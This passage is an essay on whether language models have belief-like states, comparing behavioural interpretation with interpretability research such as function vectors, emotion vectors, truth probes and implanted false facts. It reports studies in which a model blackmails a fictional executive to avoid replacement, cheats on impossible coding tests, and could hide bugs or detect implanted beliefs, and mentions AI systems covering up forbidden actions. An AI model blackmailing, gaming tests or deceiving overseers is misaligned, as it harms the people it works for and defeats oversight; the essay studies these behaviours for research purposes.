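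His programme fits well with quasi-interpretivism in one respect, because he allows the log to include "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. He later built this neutrality about minds into the word "quasi-belief".

But Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, Lewis's can use all the physical facts about the subject, and Chalmers's logger starts from a network's structure, weights, activity and history, as well as its inputs and outputs. Suppose the logger finds activity in the coding assistant that seems to represent the programmer as having a Mac, but the assistant writes for Linux and would keep doing so whatever anyone asked or told it. By Chalmers's later definition, it quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux, so the representation the logger found may be real without being a quasi-belief. In less contrived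 cases the two methods should help each other, because an inner state that guides the assistant's replies is evidence of what it would do in conversations that nobody has tried.

The log also has the fault that the forum critic complained of. It would give the same description of both networks that place the server in Dublin, at least until someone corrected them. Mechanism logging could add that one derives "Dublin or Cork" while the other looks it up, but then the prediction of the trip to Cork would come from the note about the mechanism. Chalmers could accept this, since he grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one in terms of attitudes. He defends attitudes because people can understand them, because they supply reasons, and because a purely algorithmic account may miss generalisations.

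The critic is right that the log leaves out real differences, but so does any summary, and whether this is a fault depends on what someone wants to know. How the assistant stores "Dublin or Cork" is irrelevant to why it said "Dublin", but it may be exactly what someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust the assistant after a correction.

There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. The log would then depend on choices the logger's designers made beforehand. In the simple example of the woman with the umbrella, two interpretations fitted all her choices but gave different chances of rain.

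Looking inside would sometimes decide between such interpretations. If the woman were a program that multiplied 0.2 by 10 to get the value of staying dry, a sensible logger would record a 20% chance of rain. But if the program stored only the products, 2 and 1.6, the logger would have no more evidence than someone watching her choose. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints. A logger could also record only what the interpretations have in common, as a careful observer does.

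### Function vectors

Researchers have also found inner states that don't fit easily into a log of beliefs and goals. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will probably continue with "late". It picks up the task of giving opposites from the examples, an ability known as in-context learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traces part of this ability to a state that researchers can extract and add to the model's activity in other contexts.

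In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) explain how the researchers obtain the state. Language models contain components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers identify the heads that contribute most to success at a task, average each head's output over many examples of the task, and add the averages together. The sum is a list of numbers called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity can make the model perform the task.

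The researchers considered and rejected several versions of the idea that the vector only makes certain words more likely, partly because of where in the model the vector works. A model processes text in a series of layers. Adding the vector in the late layers had almost no effect, although one might expect a simple push towards particular words to work best there. In the largest models, the effect was strongest in earlier layers and then fell most sharply. This makes sense if the vector sets off further processing, because little processing remains by the late layers. The researchers conclude that the vectors are references to functions. In this respect, the vectors resemble a line of code that calls a subroutine.

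A function vector is like a call to a subroutine, which is neither true nor false, so it resembles an intention more than a belief. Friedman and Duede report that the philosopher Williams compared intentions with function vectors and "output features", which are states that directly affect the model's next word. Both kinds of state can represent something abstract, can concern words at least ten places ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. But people who have formed an intention usually stop weighing the alternatives, and Williams found less of this commitment in models. For example, a model that has settled on "hat" to end a rhyming couplet may still be influenced by "cat" as it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also carry out plans in ways that keep a backup plan open.

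An observer who had seen only the prompt could say that the model quasi-desires to give opposites, and she would correctly predict the answer "late". She would miss that a single vector can produce this behaviour in another context, and that the vector has to act before the late layers. Her account of how the model does the task would be incomplete, but that doesn't make her prediction wrong.

### The "desperate" vector

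Anthropic's research on emotion concepts is a harder case. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write roughly 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The result for each word was its emotion vector.

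The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol she has taken for back pain, and the researchers change only the number. As the dose becomes dangerous, the model's activity moves towards the "afraid" vector and away from the "calm" one.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. In another test, the model has to write a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function takes about five times as long, so there seems to be no honest way to pass. But the test lists are evenly spaced sequences, which a formula can add up almost instantly. The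 model can cheat by checking a few numbers and applying the formula, but its function will then give wrong answers for other lists.

While the model worked, Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as the model's typical activity at that layer.

| Change inside the model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the list test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Added "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
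| Subtracted "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Added "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtracted "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The results were similar across seven impossible coding tasks. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

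The altered and unaltered models read the same emails, so an observer who matches beliefs to evidence will ascribe much the same quasi-beliefs about Kyle to both. She will probably say that adding the "desperate" vector strengthened a quasi-desire to survive. For the coding test, she will say that it strengthened a quasi-desire to pass. Both ascriptions fit, but only the vector explains why these two different quasi-desires grow together, since nothing in either one suggests that they should.

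The observer could instead ascribe a mood. People explain behaviour by desperation as well as by desire, and "quasi-desperation" would cover both the blackmail and the cheating. But the model's writing wouldn't always give her evidence of it. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model often wrote in capitals and exclaimed when it thought of cheating. When they added the "desperate" vector in the list test, however, it cheated in composed and methodical prose. She might expect any model to be desperate after failing a test several times, but this wouldn't help her tell the altered model from the unaltered one. She would have little evidence of the difference until the model cheated, whereas someone measuring the vector would know earlier.

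The results also don't fit a single quasi-desire that gets stronger or weaker. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common. At high levels, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. An observer could correctly describe the angry model as quasi-desiring revenge more than survival, but she would have had trouble predicting how much of the vector it would take to cause that change.

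Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector doesn't prove that the model uses the vector in the same way without the intervention. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail produced more activity along the "desperate" vector, even before the model began its reply. In the list test, this activity rose as the model's attempts failed, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. These findings are correlations, but they fit the results of adding the vector.

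Emotion vectors affect choices between activities too. The researchers had the model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then added a vector to the model's internal activations as it read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised an option's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over another would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". By behavioural standards these are changes in quasi-desire, so in this case the vector is part of what produces the quasi-desire rather than an alternative to it.

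Activity in the "desperate" vector doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is desperate, since the vector was also active when the model read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep quiet. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter summary of the research, describes the vectors as mainly "local", meaning that they reflect whatever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking Claude's own reactions at the end. Someone who inferred from one gloomy paragraph that Claude was in a lasting mood would therefore often predict the next paragraph badly. Emotional passages earlier in the conversation may still influence the model after the vector activity has ended, because the model can look back at them. Sofroniew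 and colleagues add that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

### How deeply does a model hold an implanted fact?

Two copies of a model may both write a cake recipe that calls for 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. One copy was prompted to use 450°F, and the other learned that temperature in training. An observer who reads the recipes will ascribe the same quasi-belief to both.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated how much such copies have in common. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer turning down a contract. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few were plainly absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

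They compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they altered the parts of the network associated with particular statements. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, much as Højmark and colleagues did with claims about graders, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

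Slocum and colleagues measured what they call "belief depth", and two of its three components are behavioural. The first is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. To test the false fact about the cake, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The prompted and trained models generally acted on the false fact in such tasks, but the directly edited models mostly did not. From these results alone, an observer would have no reason to distinguish the prompted model from the trained one.

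The second component is whether the model sticks to the fact under pressure. The researchers told each model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

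So far, a thorough observer does not need evidence from inside the systems. The copies were disposed all along to react differently to an argument, much as the two networks were to news about the server. The observer can say that one copy has a fragile quasi-belief about cakes and the other a stubborn one. In one of the less clear cases, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. Here the observer should probably report both dispositions instead of choosing a single quasi-belief.

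*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two methods. The researchers trained a model on documents that treated whichever fact was listed in a special block at the top of the prompt as true, so that users could later change its beliefs by editing the list. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting an ordinary model, but they held up less well over several turns of argument than beliefs from training on one fact. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore produce a weaker or stronger quasi-belief, depending on how the model learned to use such sentences.

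The third component of belief depth is internal. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary questions to distinguish statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false, then applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most absurd of these, the probe generally classed the false claim as true and the original fact as false, in prompted models as well as trained ones. On this test, the probe's results were less informative than the model's behaviour, because they didn't distinguish beliefs the model would abandon under argument from those it would keep.

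A stricter test gave the opposite result. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these topics, then tested each probe on the topic left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including many implanted through synthetic documents. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events set after the model's original training and three of the five set before it. So a model could defend a subtle falsehood in argument while probes of its internal activity could still distinguish that falsehood from what it had learned in the ordinary way.

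This is the study's best evidence for a difference that the behavioural tests missed, but it is easy to overinterpret. The pressure tests used the large model with one implanted fact, while the stricter probes used the small model with 40. A detectable difference also does not mean that the model secretly disbelieves the claim. One of the stricter probes may have been detecting the style of the training material. The researchers found that it relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

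The difference could still matter later. Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about synthetic documents might use such traces to infer which of its beliefs researchers had implanted. If the model then stopped acting on those beliefs, an observer could describe the change as a new quasi-belief about its training. But to predict the change, she would need to know that the model could detect the traces, and she could not learn that by testing whether it still recommends baking cakes at 450°F.

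## Does looking inside explain behaviour better?

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves, even though there are far too many positions to memorise. Every move in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, so which moves are legal depends on the colours already on the board. An observer could explain one of the model's moves by saying it quasi-believes a certain square is black. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether anything inside the model corresponded to that square.

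The researchers trained probes to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this isn't enough to show that the model represents the board, because the activity might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and reconstructed the board from that list. To test for this, the researchers altered the activity that the probes relied on, as if a disc had changed colour, but left the list of moves alone. The model's choices changed to suit the altered board, and some of its new moves were illegal on the real one.

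The experimenters established this by changing the suspected cause directly, and they could not have done so by asking for more moves. A message about a Mac, by contrast, might change a coding assistant's start-up file through several mechanisms.

### The case for inner representations

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on inner representation. Othello-GPT's record of the board carries information, as Dretske required, and helps to cause behaviour, as Fodor required. Other philosophers require the relations among a system's representations to match the relations among the things they represent. A probe of Llama 2, for example, recovered a rough world map from the model's activity as it read place names. Still others require a selection process such as evolution, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies.

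Fodor also required reasoning, and their evidence about it includes a network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Early in training, the network got every practice sum right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Much later, it got the new sums right too. Nanda and colleagues found that by then it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding by moving around it. Testing it on new sums was enough to show that it no longer relied on memorised answers, but only studying its internal workings explained how it got those sums right.

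Looking inside can also make a system seem less impressive. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a collection of rules of thumb as well as its record of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less decisive. Beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as representations, and coding agents do divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans. But the user sets the goal, each session usually starts from nothing, and training may produce a jumble of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. If small changes in wording redirect a model's behaviour, its inner representations may not guide it steadily enough to count as beliefs.

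They nevertheless expect representationalists to find the question easier than interpretivists do, because behavioural evidence is more limited for models than for people, while researchers have perfect access to a model's insides. But that access is only to the numbers in a network, not to what the numbers represent. Behavioural evidence is also better for models in one respect, because experimenters can reset a model and ask it the same question a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

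### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Economists can find out how likely a person thinks an event is by paying her for accurate forecasts. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. If she thinks the event is 70% likely, she can expect to earn 79 cents by announcing 70% but only 70 cents by announcing certainty, so she does best by reporting what she believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that money might not motivate it anyway. They recommend looking instead for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes through those marks.

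Some critics reply that a model can't keep track of the truth, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and people still keep track of the truth about many things, because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.

The argument from payment looks weaker than it did in 2024, since the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested made orderly bets for imaginary points. But it would still be worth finding something inside a network that marks sentences such as "The server is in Dublin" as true, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling such a mark belief-like.

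They use *accuracy* to mean that the statements a system marks as true should generally be true, at least where we would expect it to know. *Coherence* requires the marks to fit together, so the network shouldn't also mark "The server isn't in Dublin" as true. *Uniformity* requires the same kind of mark to work across subjects, from servers to cake recipes. *Use* requires the network to normally rely on the mark when producing its output. The more fully a state meets each condition, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

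Whether a network uses its internal record of the truth matters most for explaining its behaviour. The record could be accurate, coherent and uniform, yet have no influence on what the network writes.

### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers feed a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They record the activity at one layer for each sentence and label it according to whether the sentence is true or false. The probe receives the activity and the label but not the sentence. If it can then correctly classify activity from new sentences, the researchers infer that the activity carries information about truth.

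The simplest probes calculate

$$\Pr(\text{true})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where *h* is the list of numbers that make up the activity, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe learns *w* and *b* from the examples. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is above one half when the number is positive. One can picture *w* as a direction, with true sentences lying further along it than false ones.

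Friedman and Duede recount that Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann showed the probe's success didn't extend to sentences containing "not". Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. They found two directions related to truth in language models. One separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they are negated. The other reverses when a sentence is negated. The numbers in this table are invented to show how a probe that mixes the two directions could fail.

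| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | General + 2 × polarity-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If positive totals count as true, this probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones wrongly. Training only on affirmative sentences would not correct it, because the two directions always give the same result for those sentences.

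Marks and Tegmark report more encouraging results. They found that sufficiently large models separate true statements from false ones along a clear direction in their internal activity, and that this direction carries over from one set of statements to another. Altering activity along that direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Friedman and Duede accept that these results suggest a representation that meets the conditions of accuracy and uniformity. The evidence on use is less clear, because it is easier to show that altering a state can change a model's verdict than to show that the model normally uses that state when it writes code or gives advice.

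### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede think that such methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes, because the results can depend heavily on which labels researchers choose. Probes of Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether the labels were "black" and "white" or the equivalent of "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe trained on true and false sentences might have learned to detect what most experts believe, since experts also believe nearly all the true sentences in the training set.

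But their main worry is that probes can't distinguish believing from accepting. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "accept" for treating something as settled when deciding what to do. Suppose a hiker thinks rain is unlikely but packs as though it were certain, because getting soaked on a mountain is dangerous. In packing, she accepts that it will rain. If a friend in town offers her a small bet at even odds, she will bet on dry weather. Her belief about the rain should be the same in both settings and change only with the evidence, but what she accepts can depend on the stakes. An observer can therefore tell belief from acceptance by varying the stakes and the evidence separately.

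The coding assistant might write for Linux because it takes the programmer to be using Linux, or because it had to choose a system and treated Linux as the default. An observer could ask it how likely the programmer is to have a Mac, in a context where it doesn't need to choose a system. If the assistant answered 60%, the observer would have reason to say that it had only quasi-accepted Linux.

A truth probe might give the same reading whether a model quasi-believes something or merely accepts it, because something it merely accepts can also guide its output, turn up in many domains and fit with its other commitments. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' simpler probes didn't distinguish fragile quasi-beliefs from stubborn ones.

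Researchers could try to train a better probe on examples of belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede reply that designing the right training set would be a research project. The training set would also depend on behaviour, because someone would first have to sort the examples by how the model acts when the stakes change. That is a serious limit, but the probe could still be useful. Similarly, a doctor can learn to recognise a disease on a scan by comparing patients' scans with their later symptoms, and then detect it in new patients before symptoms appear.

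Their alternative is what they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. Experimenters treat the model as a participant in a conversation and vary conditions such as its training, its standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can still access. Their tests should also be severe enough that a system without the capacity in question would almost certainly fail.

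Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, their stated views shifted significantly, and so did their choices. Because this finding can be stated without crediting the models with genuine beliefs, as Friedman and Duede observe, it is in effect a finding about quasi-beliefs.

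However, one of their examples from neuroscience favours combining the two approaches. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but after watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a mechanism for filtering them. The researchers learned what to look for by watching behaviour, but they had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism.

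### What an agent's choices reveal

An observer can sometimes recover detailed information about the world from an agent's choices alone. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. The state and the action fix the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change.

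The experimenter gives the agent goals, each of which can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal of up to *n* steps.

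Suppose a robot knows a door that sticks and opens on 70% of pushes. The experimenter tells the robot that it will succeed if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most six times in ten pushes, or if it presses a green button and the door opens at least seven times. The probability of at least seven openings is about 65%, so a robot that chooses well presses green. If the experimenter raises the cutoff by one, so that red wins with seven openings or fewer, the robot should switch to red. The switch shows that the door opens on somewhere between 65% and 74% of pushes, and longer sequences would narrow this range.

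Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure based on either-or choices like this works for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. If *P* is the true probability of some transition and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has a probability of one half, the choices of an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps give an estimate of that probability to within 0.1. If the agent is guaranteed to do at least half as well as possible, its choices on goals of up to 101 steps give the same precision. Choices on goals that concern only the next state reveal nothing about the probabilities, because an agent can choose optimally for such goals whatever the probabilities are, as Richens and colleagues show by constructing one.

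The two interpretations of the woman with the umbrella arose because an observer could change the probabilities attributed to her and adjust her utilities to compensate. The observer can't do that here, because the experimenter sets the goals and success means achieving them. Richens and colleagues also contrast their theorem with Savage's. One can fit beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random, but this shows nothing about what the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, and infer that its choices must reflect how the world really works.

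Their assumptions are strict, but the procedure can still work when some of them are violated. They tested it in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to randomness.

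The theorem only narrows the gap between behavioural and inner accounts. If an agent reliably achieves long and varied goals, its dispositions must contain accurate information about its environment, so an observer who ascribes true quasi-beliefs to it isn't just projecting her own knowledge. But this doesn't show that any part of the agent represents the environment. If the vacuum cleaner that steers by an enormous table had rows for every goal as well as every history, an observer could recover the same probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. And if an agent has learned a great deal but plans badly, a probe may find knowledge that the procedure misses because the agent's choices don't show it.

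### What feedback can't guarantee

Asking the agent what it knows would be simpler, if developers could be sure of an honest answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest answer, which they define as the one the agent itself considers most probable.

Suppose developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and reward it for agreeing with an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The agent might learn to give its own best judgement, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Both kinds get full reward in training. They differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent then reports the bug, while the simulator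 says the code is fine.

They prove that if a training method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, it may produce the simulator even with perfect feedback. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be a simulator. The result for perfect feedback shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and real training may favour honesty. The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

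When the agent says the code is fine, an observer who can't see the bug can ascribe to it either a quasi-belief that the code works and a quasi-desire to be honest, or a quasi-belief that the code is broken and a quasi-desire for approval. Someone who planted the bug could test which is right. But there may be no such test for questions whose answers nobody can check.

The theorem applies only to methods that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it leaves open whether feedback based on inner states would do better. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying such feedback. But a truth probe also learns from labels people supply, so it might detect what people would judge to be true, and this would go unnoticed for the same reason.

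### Where the tools stand

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

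One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

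Some newer tools translate a model's activity into words. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers by estimating how activity there tends to affect later output. It averages this estimate over many positions in texts, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activity together and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Goldstein and Levinstein mention another tool, a language model trained to take a network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English.

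Because developers may learn less from what models write, Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activity directly. But tools that read out concepts still face the problem Chalmers raised for thought logging, because a list of active concepts doesn't show what the model believes.

### Which questions need which evidence?

An observer needs only quasi-attitudes and well-chosen tests to predict which start-up file the assistant will write, or how a long debate will change a model's advice. The same method can explain more than some advocates of looking inside suggest. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about a model that interviews job applicants, rejects some because of their race and gives other reasons. An auditor could submit the same interview with only the applicant's race changed. If the recommendation changed too, she would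 know that race had made a difference, whatever reasons the model gave.

We need to know about a model's inner states to predict what else will change when engineers edit its weights, to tell whether a single state produces both the file paths and the start-up file, or to explain how a network adds numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

Questions about belief and deception usually need both behavioural and internal evidence. Suppose the assistant tells the programmer that it has tested a script, and the logs show that it hasn't. It may have lied or lost track. If it tells another agent in the same session that the script is untested, its behaviour suggests it hadn't lost track. A probe that detected "untested" as the assistant wrote to the programmer would strengthen that evidence, but only if researchers had already checked that such readings predict what the model does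 in other settings.
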